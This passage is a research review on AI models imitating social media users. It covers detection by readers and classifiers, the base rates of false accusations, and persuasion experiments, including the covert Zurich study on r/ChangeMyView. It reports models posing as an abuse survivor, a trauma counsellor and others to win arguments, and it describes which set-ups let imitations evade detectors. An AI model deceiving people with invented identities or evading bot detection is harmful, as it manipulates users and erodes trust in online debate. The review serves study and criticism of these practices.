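Other studies found short texts much less useful. *PersonalBench* reports that LUAR separated bloggers with an AUC of 0.76 from single posts and 0.96 from five posts combined. In German texts, *GerAV* (2026) found that accuracy depended strongly on length and was nine percentage points higher when the method could use several of an author's messages together. *Unfair Mistakes on Social Media* (2025) discarded Reddit comments of fewer than 128 words, which made up most of its data, because shorter texts gave unstable results.

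The finding that models usually fail authorship tests therefore does not extend to single comments. A model that can't sustain the caretaker's style for 700 words might imitate it for nine words, and a test would have too little text to detect the difference. Sawant's figures are consistent with this. With five posts combined, the imitations were at least 0.12 further from the target than another blogger's posts were, but with single posts the gap could be as small as 0.03.

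The findings apply better to a fake account that posts for months under someone's name, because an investigator can combine its comments. Even then, comments differ from product reviews in more than length. They respond to other people, and a person may be chatty in one thread and curt in the next. Consistent writers were the easiest to imitate, so this variation could make convincing forgeries harder to produce, but it would also make genuine comments harder to verify.

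### When a forged post carries a real person's name

Suppose an abusive post appears under the caretaker's name and he denies writing it. Investigators used to consider mainly whether he or someone else wrote it. Now they must also consider whether someone used a model to imitate him, and the same test result can have quite different implications for that possibility.

For example, suppose a test accepts 90% of the accused man's genuine texts, 5% of strangers' texts and 30% of a good model's imitations (about what Gemini 3 Pro achieved). The abusive post is then 18 times as likely to pass if he wrote it as if a stranger did, but only 3 times as likely as if a forger used that model. It is 7 times as likely to fail if the forger wrote it as if he did, because 70% of imitations fail and only 10% of his own texts do. Failing would therefore be useful evidence for his defence, while passing would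 be weak evidence against him.

A failure to match the target's style can mislead, because the target might have written an abusive message and had a chatbot tidy it up, which could remove their usual style. Mikros (2025), in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, notes that such mixed texts don't fit the categories that older attribution methods assume. He also expects the possibility of AI forgery to help defence lawyers cast doubt on real evidence and to make it harder for prosecutors to argue from similarity of style. He recommends that experts treat AI involvement as a competing explanation, report their uncertainty and validate their methods on the same kind of text as the disputed one.

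That last recommendation is hard to follow for short comments. US federal judges deciding whether to admit expert evidence consider, among other things, whether the method has a known error rate. A rate measured on 700-word reviews or against an older model doesn't establish the method's error rate for a nine-word comment.

A false accusation is more likely when investigators search a crowd for the author than when they test one suspect. If a town forum has 1,000 members and the test wrongly attributes 10.4% of different-author pairs to the same author, comparing one anonymous comment with every member's writing would implicate about 104 people who did not write it.

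## Human readers and automatic detectors: who can tell?

People who read online comments more often wonder whether a human wrote them than whether a particular person did, which is what authorship tests address. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) tested the same models with and without a persona prompt and found that the prompt can make it much harder to tell whether the writer is human.

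### The same models with and without a persona

Each judge held two text conversations at once, one with a person and one with a model, and had up to five minutes to decide which was which. The participants were 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a site where researchers recruit paid participants for studies. The plain prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the judge that it was human. It also included recent news and the instructions that the human participants had received. The persona prompt added an instruction to act as a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang.

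The table shows how often judges picked the model as the human. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Prompt | Students | Prolific | All judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| GPT-4.5 | Plain | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | Persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | Plain | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | Plain | 17% | 25% | 21% |
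| ELIZA | None | 18% | 27% | 23% |

The researchers included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that judges could spot a weak imitation. GPT-4.5 with the plain prompt did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. When GPT-4.5 used the persona, judges picked it over the real person as the human almost three times in four. Bergen comments in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that takes.

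Judges could only compare each conversation with their own idea of how people and chatbots write, and GPT-4.5's persona evidently fitted their idea of a person better than many real people did. The human participants were not coached, and Jones and Bergen suggest that these participants might have matched the model if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

The researchers chose this persona because it had done best of five prompts in an earlier trial, so an ordinary persona prompt would probably fool fewer people. The chosen persona also combined an identity with a writing style, and the experiment can't show which mattered more.

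A longer conversation helped judges only a little, if at all. In a repeat with 205 people from Prolific and a fixed time of 15 minutes, judges picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time and Llama 56% of the time, both with the persona prompt. They picked ELIZA, which did not have the prompt, 17% of the time. Llama's rate was lower than its 65% with Prolific judges in five minutes, but the two groups were different people.

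Judges made small talk in 61% of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most accurate when they typed something strange or tried to override the model's instructions. Few judges did either, and those who did may have been better at the task anyway. Judges who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were not consistently more accurate.

### Reading a thread

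Forum readers usually can't question the writers, and they see several people talking to one another. *The Collective Turing Test* (*Scientific Reports*, 2026) studied this situation. The researchers took Reddit threads from December 2023 and had GPT-4o or Llama 3 replace every comment, keeping the order of replies and each comment's approximate length. They showed 203 people the real and generated versions side by side and asked which was human.

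Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues give the prompt in *A Collective Turing Test of LLMs*, the study's supplement. The prompt contained style rules covering the purpose of commenting, agreement with others, originality, length, punctuation, paragraphs, spelling mistakes and emoji. It contained no individual personas, so it specified no age, job or opinions.

Readers choosing between a real thread and a generated one were right 61% of the time overall, with 66% accuracy against GPT-4o and 56% against Llama 3. The paper treats the 39% error rate as a pass because it exceeds the 30% often associated with Turing's original test. However, random guessing would give a 50% error rate, so these readers still had some ability to tell the threads apart.

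Threads of eight comments were easier to judge than single comments, but threads of 16 were not, perhaps because readers lost concentration. Readers who rarely or never used Reddit did about ten percentage points worse than those who used it at least sometimes, but this difference was only just statistically significant.

The researchers also looked at the explanations of the 58 readers who were right at least 80% of the time. Most mentioned style, such as comments that were too formal or polite. About a fifth said that the commenters agreed too much or lacked personality, even though the prompt discouraged open agreement. Another 14% mentioned length, which the researchers had matched. They suggest that the models may have conveyed less in the same number of words, which would make a comment feel longer than it was.

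### Trusting and suspicious readers

Readers of single SynthPAI comments also performed close to chance, and they erred by judging most comments to be human. Readers can make the opposite mistake too. In *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle* (2025), participants judged Japanese texts on a scale with a neutral midpoint. They correctly identified text by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 as machine-written in 56.8% of judgements, but human text as human in only 31.5%. Readers who suspect every text will catch many machine-written ones, but they will also wrongly suspect human writers.

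Suspicion can also grow within a community. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, studied a year of posts on r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum whose members judge together whether images and videos are real. Their collective verdicts were right 72% of the time, but they became more likely to call real material fake over the year. Images and videos offer different clues from text, so the accuracy may not carry over to comments, though the growing suspicion might.

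The difficulty extends beyond informal writing to news. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, collected 2,318 judgements of news texts from 1,054 people, who could not reliably distinguish human writing from the output of any of six models, some with only about 7 billion parameters. Participants who said they knew the subject well were more accurate, which is consistent with regular Reddit users being better at judging Reddit threads.

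### Nine models, three platforms and five set-ups

Classifiers do much better than this when they can learn from examples. In *AI-generated language remains systematically distinguishable from human communication*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) tested nine open-weight models on replies from X, Bluesky and Reddit. Eight had 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the ninth had 70 billion. The paper is the published version of their 2025 work on a computational Turing test, with a revised method and somewhat different figures.

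The researchers compared five set-ups, each of which added something to the one before:

1. The model received only the post that it had to answer.
2. It also received a persona description, which another model had written from up to 30 of the user's messages.
3. It also received ten of the user's past replies as examples of style.
4. It also received earlier posts by the user that resembled the new conversation.
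5. The researchers also fine-tuned it on messages from the users it would imitate.

They then trained a classifier based on BERT, a small language model that researchers often use to sort texts. Its training data paired each generated reply with the real user's reply to the same post. The classifier saw only the text of the replies. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The paper gives several accuracy ranges, which belong to different set-ups.

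| What the model's replies came from | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Persona description alone | At least 87% for every model and platform |
| Each model's best set-up | About 75–85% for the models that were hardest to detect |
| Best set-up, then the most human-looking of 20 replies | Typically 5–10 percentage points lower again |

The paper's introduction gives a single range of 70–80%, which best fits the last row, so it describes imitations that took considerable effort. Replies written with an ordinary persona prompt were much easier to detect.

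In the 2025 version by Pagan and colleagues, the classifier's minimum for persona descriptions was 85%. That version compared generated replies with randomly chosen human messages, which might have been about other subjects. The published comparison is fairer because the generated and human replies answer the same post.

Adding a persona description to the plain prompt barely changed the classifier's accuracy, and raised it slightly for some models. Adding examples of the user's replies lowered accuracy by about 2–10 percentage points, and adding related posts lowered it by another 2–3 points. Schwager and colleagues similarly found that their models learned more from a user's history than from a biography.

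Fine-tuning often made instruction-tuned models harder to detect, but it made several base models easier to detect. *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (2026) reports that fine-tuned replies were closer to human text than prompted ones, so the effect probably depends on the model and the training examples.

The persona that doubled GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test differed from the persona description that failed, which may explain the apparent conflict between the results. Jones and Bergen's persona told the model to use slang, which removed the assistant-like manner that judges were watching for. Pagan and colleagues' descriptions summarised a user's interests, usual topics and communication style, much as "brief and sarcastic" might summarise the caretaker. A small model may not be able to turn such a summary into a typical reply, and a trained classifier can still detect traces of the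 model's usual style.

Some of those habits are simple. The instruction-tuned models wrote fewer abusive replies than people did, most models wrote longer replies, and many used far more hashtags. In the best set-ups, hashtags were largely no longer a clue that a model had written the reply. Average word length became the most useful clue on two of the three platforms, and differences in abusive language remained.

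### Sounding human and saying what the user meant

A reply can become harder to detect without getting closer to what the target user said. Pagan and colleagues measured closeness with cosine similarity, where higher scores mean closer meanings. The median similarity to the real reply was lower with the set-up that best avoided detection than with the persona set-up, falling from 0.27 to 0.25 on Bluesky, from 0.16 to 0.14 on X and from 0.18 to 0.17 on Reddit.

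These changes are small. The 2025 version reported larger ones, such as a fall from 0.34 to 0.28 on Bluesky, so the revision weakened this part of the evidence.

When the researchers picked the reply closest in meaning to the real one from 20 candidates, median similarity rose to 0.51 on Bluesky, 0.35 on X and 0.41 on Reddit, but the replies did not consistently become harder to detect. When they picked the most human-looking candidate instead, detection became harder, but similarity stayed about the same as with a persona description alone. The first method required the real reply, which someone imitating a user in a new conversation wouldn't have.

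One likely reason is that a bland reply can be moderately close to many things the real user might have said. "Parking charges are hard on commuters" shares its subject with most complaints about the station, but it sounds like an assistant. "80 quid a month to leave my car in a puddle. lovely" sounds human because it is specific, but the puddle makes it a worse match if the real user complained about the ticket machine instead.

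The models tended towards the same safe content. On Reddit, when a model was given persona descriptions, its replies to the same post for different users had a median similarity of about 0.36, compared with about 0.19 for replies by two real people. Fine-tuning nearly removed this gap, but it did not bring the replies closer to what each user had said.

Pagan and colleagues describe sounding human and matching the user's meaning as competing goals, but their candidate replies suggest a weaker conflict. Choosing the most human-sounding candidate and choosing the one closest in meaning led to the same reply slightly more often than chance would predict. If the goals conflicted strongly, the two choices should have matched less often. A separate test of how the models sampled words provides better evidence of a conflict, because the settings that made replies harder to detect also steadily reduced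 their similarity to the real ones.

### Detectors for models they have not seen

A classifier trained on the output of nine known models has an advantage over a forum moderator, who rarely knows which model might have written a post. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2026) tested detection on text from unfamiliar sources.

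The researchers first built a dataset of 263,594 pairs of real and generated messages in 17 languages. One model described each of 6,326 Reddit and Telegram users from samples of their conversations. Two other models, Google's Gemma 3n with 8 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen3 with 235 billion, then wrote messages as those users in real threads. In half of the conditions, the researchers also gave these models five of the user's past threads on similar subjects. They matched the approximate length of the real messages and removed some typographical signs of machine writing.

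The researchers compared existing detectors, which needed no training on these messages, with several they trained on part of the dataset. They tested all the detectors on messages from users excluded from training, and then on Fox8-23, an older Twitter collection that includes posts by real bots. Those bots could be identified from their posts, for example because some revealed that a language model was writing them.

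The results below are AUCs, so random guessing would give 0.5. To score a whole account, the researchers averaged the detector's scores for all of that user's messages.

| Detector | Single imitations | Single posts in Fox8-23 | Whole accounts in Fox8-23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GECScore (existing) | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Binoculars (existing) | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| FastDetectGPT (existing) | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
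| XLM-RoBERTa (trained on imitations) | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| mBERT (trained on imitations) | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

The trained detectors were excellent on new users when the text came from the same two models as in training. Their scores for single posts fell sharply on Fox8-23, where the models, the platform and the instructions were all different. Much of what they had learned must therefore have been specific to the imitations they were trained on.

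Detection was harder when the imitating model was given the user's past threads. XLM-RoBERTa's AUC was 0.95 for those messages and 0.99 for the others. Short messages were also harder to detect, with an AUC of 0.92 for those of up to 50 characters and 0.99 for those of more than 150. But even a text as short as the caretaker's can contain useful clues if the detector was trained on output from the model that wrote it.

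The existing detectors identified Qwen3's messages less reliably than Gemma's. FastDetectGPT's AUC was 0.74 for Gemma's messages and 0.63 for Qwen3's. Trokhymovych and colleagues attribute the difference to model size, but the two models also come from different companies and were trained differently. In Pagan and colleagues' study, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters was no harder to detect than one with 8 billion from the same family. Larger models may well be harder to detect, but these studies don't isolate the effect of size.

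### Why a whole account is easier to judge

The same mBERT detector's AUC on real bots rose from 0.72 to 0.99 when it judged whole accounts instead of single posts. Averaging across an account's posts works because people and bots sometimes write posts that look like each other's, but neither is likely to do so every time.

Suppose a detector gives human posts an average score of 0.3 and bot posts an average of 0.5. Suppose also that individual scores typically vary by 0.25 in either direction (their standard deviation). One post is then weak evidence, because the variation is larger than the gap of 0.2. If the scores of different posts vary independently, their average varies much less:

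variation of the average = variation of one post / √n

With n = 25 posts, the variation falls to 0.25 / √25, or 0.05, while the gap between people and bots stays at 0.2. If the scores follow a bell curve, the AUC rises from about 0.71 for one post to more than 0.99 for 25.

In practice, an account's posts are not fully independent. Someone who writes formally will consistently get high scores, and averaging can't correct that. This is probably one reason mBERT's AUC with 20 posts per user was about 0.97, slightly below what the formula predicts.

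Averaging across posts becomes more reliable as an account posts more, but flagging the account as soon as one post looks suspicious makes a false accusation more likely with each post. If a detector wrongly flags 2% of human posts and its errors are independent, a real person with 100 posts has a probability of 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%, of having at least one flagged.

The advantage also depends on one writer having produced most of the account's text. It doesn't help with a single abusive message under the caretaker's name, or with a new account that has posted twice. If a real person uses a chatbot to tidy up one post in five, the account's average falls between a person's and a bot's, and neither label is clearly correct.

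### Why readers fail where classifiers succeed

Training explains much of why a program can recognise machine text almost perfectly while people choose a chatbot over a real person. AUC measures how often a detector would pick the human text from a pair, so it allows a rough comparison with readers. The readers of Reddit threads were right 61% of the time, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.61. Detectors not trained on the imitations scored 0.65–0.68 on Trokhymovych and colleagues' dataset. Readers and these detectors appear to be in the same range, but the texts differed, so the figures don't show which would do better on the same task.

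The classifiers had been trained on thousands of labelled messages from the same models they later had to recognise. Jones and Bergen's judges were not even told after each round whether they had been right. Jones and Bergen say it remains to be tested whether practice with feedback would make people better at recognising models.

Classifiers can combine many clues that are too slight for a reader to notice. Slightly longer words tell a reader nothing in a single nine-word comment, but a classifier trained on thousands of comments can learn how much weight to give them. Readers tend to look for obvious signs, such as politeness or perfect spelling, which a prompt can easily change. A persona can therefore remove the signs that people know about and still leave enough others for a classifier to identify the text as machine-written.

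That explanation has a limit, because the trained classifiers' success depended on familiar material. On single posts from Fox8-23, their AUC was about 0.72, not far above what people achieved with Reddit threads. A moderator judging one short comment from an unknown model faces conditions closer to that test than to the ones that produced near-perfect scores.

The age of the models also limits these findings, since none of the experiments used a model released in 2026. The Reddit readers saw text by GPT-4o and Llama 3, and the most recent model in the Turing test was GPT-5. Pagan and colleagues used mainly small models, so their accuracy of at least 87% is weak evidence of how detectable the largest commercial models are. The result for whole accounts is even more dated, because the Fox8-23 bots used 2023 technology. Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that detectors which do well on those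 bots may struggle with more advanced ones.

Human readers will probably find newer models even harder to detect, since GPT-4.5 already fooled most judges. The effect on classifiers' accuracy is harder to predict. Newer models write better, but their makers also train them further as assistants, and instruction-tuned models were usually easier to detect than base models.

### How many flagged accounts belong to real people?

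Even a very accurate detector can flag more real people than bots if bots are rare. For example, if a hypothetical detector catches 95% of bot accounts and wrongly flags 2% of real people, the share of its flags that are wrong in a set of 10,000 accounts depends on how many of those accounts are bots.

| Bots among 10,000 accounts | Bots flagged | Real people flagged | Flagged accounts that belong to real people |
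|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 950 | 180 | 16% |
| 100 | 95 | 198 | 68% |
| 10 | About 10 | About 200 | 95% |

In a group of 100 bots and 9,900 real people, a detector that wrongly flags 2% of real people will flag 198 of them, or about two for every bot.

The AUC doesn't show this, because it compares one random bot with one random person as if they were equally common. It also summarises every threshold, so a moderator can't tell from a score of 0.99 how many people a particular threshold would wrongly flag.

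A stricter threshold would protect more people but miss more bots. Suppose it wrongly flags only 0.1% of real people and catches 60% of bots. Among the same 10,000 accounts with 100 bots, it would flag about 10 people and 60 bots, and miss the other 40 bots. Only about 14% of the flagged accounts would belong to real people. Which threshold is better depends on what happens to flagged accounts, because a ban harms an account's owner much more than an extra check does.

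Pagan and colleagues found that their classifier mistook human replies for machine text more often than the reverse. People whose ordinary writing resembles a chatbot's could be flagged repeatedly across forums that use similar detectors.

Trokhymovych and colleagues say that nobody should use their models to ban accounts automatically and that a person should review any punishment. But a reviewer who only rereads the posts would rely on the same judgement that failed in the reader experiments. Evidence beyond the text, such as when the account posts and which other accounts it is connected to, would help more. Trokhymovych and colleagues note that practical bot-detection systems typically combine such evidence with the text. Platforms hold much more of it than outside researchers or ordinary users do.

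## Experiments on persuasion, including the covert study on Reddit

To test whether a speaker persona makes a message more persuasive, researchers have to compare messages written with and without it. Many experiments instead vary the information the model is given about its reader, which tests audience targeting. The best-known field study, carried out secretly on Reddit, combined speaker personas with audience targeting.

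### GPT-4 as a Democrat or a Republican

Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, tested speaker personas on 4,955 Americans, about half of them Democrats and half Republicans. Most participants read three messages of under 200 words, on vaccine mandates, election rigging and deportations, and then rated their support for a position on each issue. A control group gave ratings without reading anything. GPT-4 wrote some of the messages with instructions to adopt the language and beliefs of a partisan Democrat or Republican, and others without a persona. Eight political consultants wrote the rest.

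The table shows how much more persuasive one kind of message was than another, in points on a 100-point scale.

| Comparison | Messages for the position | Messages against it |
|---|---|---|
| Persona from the reader's party, over persona from the other party | +1.7 | +0.6 |
| Persona from the reader's party, over no persona | +1.2 | −1.3 |
| Persona from the reader's party, over consultants | +4.2 | +1.1 |
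| No persona, over consultants | +3.0 | +2.4 |

Only the +4.2 and the two figures in the last row are statistically significant. GPT-4 did at least as well as the consultants, but the persona had no reliable effect. The consultants were all Democrats, and the persona messages beat theirs only on right-leaning positions, such as the claim that elections are rigged.

Two issues were exceptions. A persona from the reader's own party was more persuasive than one from the other party by 4.3 points when arguing that elections are rigged, and by 3.7 points when arguing against vaccine mandates. On vaccine mandates, though, the matching persona did no better than GPT-4 without a persona, so the gap came from the other party's persona doing worse. A persona from the other party may therefore make an argument less persuasive even where a matching one doesn't help.

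The persona in this experiment was weak. The researchers told GPT-4 not to reveal its supposed party, and readers saw no name or profile. When asked, readers identified the persona's party correctly only 46% of the time. The prompt also told GPT-4 to choose arguments that a member of that party would find persuasive, so when the reader belonged to the same party, the message was also targeted at them. The result therefore applies to partisan language and arguments. The experiment didn't test open claims of identity such as "I've voted Republican all my life", which the researchers note real influence operations might use to greater effect.

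### Fitting the message to the reader

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, studied audience targeting in 600 short written debates with 900 participants. Each participant debated either GPT-4 or another person. In half of the conditions, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and politics. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

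With this information, GPT-4 raised the odds of greater agreement by 81.2% compared with a human opponent who had no information. The paper also expresses this result as a 64.4% chance that GPT-4 would be the more persuasive of the two, leaving out ties:

1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 0.644

Without personal information, GPT-4's odds were 21.9% higher than the human opponent's, which was not a significant difference. The paper originally reported that having the information made GPT-4 significantly more persuasive. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* (September 2026) because of a calculation error. GPT-4's odds were 48.7% higher with the information than without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6%. The study therefore shows that GPT-4 with personal information beat human debaters, but not that the information was the reason.

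Much larger experiments found that audience targeting helps only slightly. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers tried three kinds of personalization: putting the participant's views in the prompt, fine-tuning models on personalized conversations, and training a separate model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that participant. On average, personalization added 0.43 percentage points to the change in opinion, and no method added more than one point.

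Telling a model to provide information moved opinions by 10.6 points relative to a control group, compared with 8.3 points for a prompt that only asked it to be persuasive. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Moral reframing, which means presenting a position in terms of the reader's values, moved opinions less than the simple prompt. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues had expected moral reframing to be one way a partisan persona would persuade people.

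A social-media comment is more like a single message than a conversation. In the trials, conversations were 41–52% more persuasive than 200-word messages from the same models. The reported differences imply that a single message still moved opinions by about seven points. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes the research on personalization as conflicting. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz et al., 2024) found that ChatGPT could write effective messages tailored to readers' personality traits or moral values in advertising, health and politics. Psychological traits may be more useful for persuasion than age or employment. People also reveal what matters to them during a conversation, so giving the model a profile of them may add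 little.

These experiments used models that are now old. The most capable ones tested by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues were available in May 2025. The more recent *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared the tactics of human and model persuaders. The models used more flattery, analogies and appeals to principle, while the humans made more false statements. Engaging personally with the listener was associated with greater success, but the association was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tactics tested. The persuaders also chose their own tactics, so even a stronger association would not have shown that a tactic caused the success.

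A model's advantage over human persuaders may shrink with repeated contact. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports that deceptive models became less persuasive over successive questions, while truthful models and paid human persuaders did not. An account that misleads the same readers for months might therefore lose some of its influence, and an experiment with a single message would not detect that loss.

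### The covert study on r/ChangeMyView

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted model-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People there post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply makes them reconsider, they award its writer a "delta". The researchers have not made their names public. Their extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, describes the method and main results.

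A model first excluded posts that nobody could answer without knowledge of events after 2023. The software then assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions, balancing them by topic and reading difficulty:

- **Generic:** the models received only the post.
- **Personalization:** the models also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, as guessed by another model from the poster's last 100 posts and comments.
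- **Community aligned:** a version of GPT-4o, fine-tuned on earlier comments that had won deltas, wrote the reply.

In the generic and personalization conditions, the replies came from a mix of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. The software generated 16 candidate replies to each post, and a model chose the winner through a knockout tournament. An account posted the winning reply after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes. The researchers state that one of them reviewed every comment for harmful content.

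They commented on 1,061 posts but left out those that were later missing from the forum, which reduced the sample to 478.

| Condition | Comments that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalization | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Community aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human baseline | 2.7% | 2–3% |

Personalization had little effect here too. If the three conditions were about the same size, each had roughly 160 posts, and the gap between personalized and generic comments was about two deltas. A gap of two deltas is far too small to show a difference, but the groups were also too small to rule out a moderate effect.

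The community-aligned comments did worst of the three types, even though the model that wrote them was trained on successful comments from the same forum. This suggests that matching a community's style doesn't by itself make a comment persuasive. But only one model wrote those comments, while three models wrote the others, so the choice of model may explain part of the gap.

According to the abstract, no user ever suggested that AI had written the comments, but Reddit's own systems were better at detecting the accounts. *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* (Alpert and Adams, 2025) reports that the researchers disclosed 34 accounts and that Reddit removed 21 of them. A spokesperson told Research Live that Reddit had identified most of the accounts before the experiment became public (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*). The other 13 accounts apparently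 kept posting until the researchers had finished.

### The invented identities

Many of the model's comments claimed a false identity. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one account that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape and another that criticised Black Lives Matter "as a Black man". A third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* reports that another posed as a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse. Other accounts posed as a surrogate mother, doctors, lawyers and veterans.

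These identities often served as evidence for an argument. The supposed shelter worker wrote that setting men against women hurts the most vulnerable people, and cited what they had "seen firsthand" as proof. Readers who believed that the commenter worked at a shelter had a reason to believe the claim, which would otherwise have been only a stranger's opinion.

Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the comments, which the moderators had released with Reddit's permission. Using a Llama model to label them, they found that 42.9% of the comments claimed a personal, professional or demographic identity, 74.8% referred to outside sources such as laws or research, and 64.7% appealed to the writer's own experience. Only 3.9% claimed formal qualifications, so the false authority usually rested on supposed personal experience rather than credentials.

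Jaidka and Ahmed also report that 46.1% of the comments referred to the reader's identity. This figure probably overstates how often the comments targeted their audience, because their examples include comments that mentioned teenagers or Americans only as part of the subject.

It is unclear why the models invented so many identities. As the abstract describes them, none of the three conditions assigned a persona. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* suggests that the identities belonged to the personalization condition. But if the conditions were of similar size, only about a third of the comments would have been personalized, and 42.9% claimed an identity, so personalization can't be the whole explanation. The tournament may have contributed, because a judge selecting persuasive replies might favor a moving personal story.

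The released comments do not show which condition each belonged to, and Jaidka and Ahmed did not test whether comments that claimed an identity won more deltas. The study therefore shows that models will use false identities when trying to persuade, but not that the identities made them more persuasive.

### What the deltas can and can't show

The model-written comments won deltas three to six times as often as people's comments did. The researchers randomly assigned posts to the three kinds of model-written comment, so they can compare those conditions fairly. But they did not assign any posts to receive a human-written reply for comparison. The human baseline comes from ordinary users, who chose which posts to answer and how much effort to make. Few of them would have drafted 16 replies and posted the best, as the researchers' system did.

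The abstract partly answers this objection. The researchers also compared the comments with those of experienced users who had already earned at least 30 deltas, and the personalized comments had a higher success rate than 98% of those users. Replying quickly did not explain the advantage, and the results were similar across topics. The comparison with experienced users makes it unlikely that the advantage came only from careless human comments, but it can't replace random assignment because those users still chose their own posts.

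The missing posts create a more serious problem. According to The Decoder, the accounts made 1,783 comments in all and received 137 deltas, a success rate of 7.7%. This is less than half the rates of 17–18% in the abstract. The two sets of figures don't cover the same comments, because the researchers wrote the abstract before the experiment had ended, but leaving out missing posts could account for much of the gap. If the three conditions were equal in size, the abstract's rates imply about 70 deltas:

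478 × (0.180 + 0.168 + 0.090) / 3 ≈ 70

Dividing the 70 deltas by all 1,061 posts would give a rate of 6.6%. That is a minimum, since some of the missing posts may also have led to deltas. The published rates would be too high if the missing posts were deleted by posters who had no interest in debate, but too low if they were deleted by posters embarrassed at losing the argument. The researchers do not state in the abstract whether they also left missing posts out of the human baseline. A rate of 7.7% would still be almost three times the baseline of 2.7%, but that comparison is fair only if the researchers counted both the same way.

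A delta also covers several kinds of change. *Change My View?* (2026) distinguishes full reversals, modifications of a view, and concessions, in which the poster grants a good point without changing sides. The caretaker could give a delta to someone who pointed out that hospital visitors need the station car park, while still supporting the charge for everyone else. This doesn't by itself explain why the models won more deltas, since human commenters also receive them for partial changes. But it makes a delta a poor measure of how far someone's opinion moved. The researchers also did not ask posters later whether they still held the new view.

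Alpert and Adams raise the possibility that some of the posters were bots, in which case one model may have been persuading another. Researchers who want to study only human debate sometimes avoid recent posts for this reason. *I understand your perspective*, a 2026 paper on model persuasion, uses r/ChangeMyView comments written before 2016. If some of the commenters were bots and were good at winning deltas, they would have raised the supposedly human baseline, and the real gap between models and people would be larger than it seems. Nobody knows how many posters or commenters were bots.

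The covert model-written comments probably won deltas more often than ordinary users' comments. The size of the advantage is much less certain, and the study provides no evidence of lasting changes in belief.

### The ethical dispute

The researchers contacted the forum's moderators on 17 March 2025, after finishing the experiment, and the moderators told users about it on 26 April. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and the moderators objected to the breach of that rule, the profiling of users and the false claims of trauma. They also complained that the researchers had switched from the "values-based" arguments in their original plan to personalized ones without a new ethics review.

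404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* shows that the profiling prompt falsely told the models that the users had given informed consent.

The researchers argued that people on r/ChangeMyView ask for opposing arguments, that disclosure would have made the study impossible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. They also said they had checked every comment for harm. The moderators replied that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on users who had not consented.

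The researchers had some reason not to disclose the experiment, because a test on old posts can't show how an unsuspecting person reacts to a live reply. But that does not justify inventing an abuse survivor and a counsellor. The experiment compared generic, personalized and community-aligned comments, and none of these required a false identity. The manual checks make the deception worse, since they mean a person approved the comments that used these identities.

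In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst says researchers may do without consent only if the risk is no greater than in daily life, no other method can answer the question, and the knowledge likely to be gained justifies the study. Afterwards, they must inform the participants and let them withdraw their data. Hurst would also have required the moderators' permission, just as a study in a school needs the school's permission. She thinks the trauma therapist persona would probably have ruled out treating the study as low-risk, but adds that an ethics committee might not have foreseen that persona.

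Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, was harsher, calling the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether people would still trust the forum if they could not be sure they were debating a person. A loss of trust would also harm users who never saw any of the AI-written comments.

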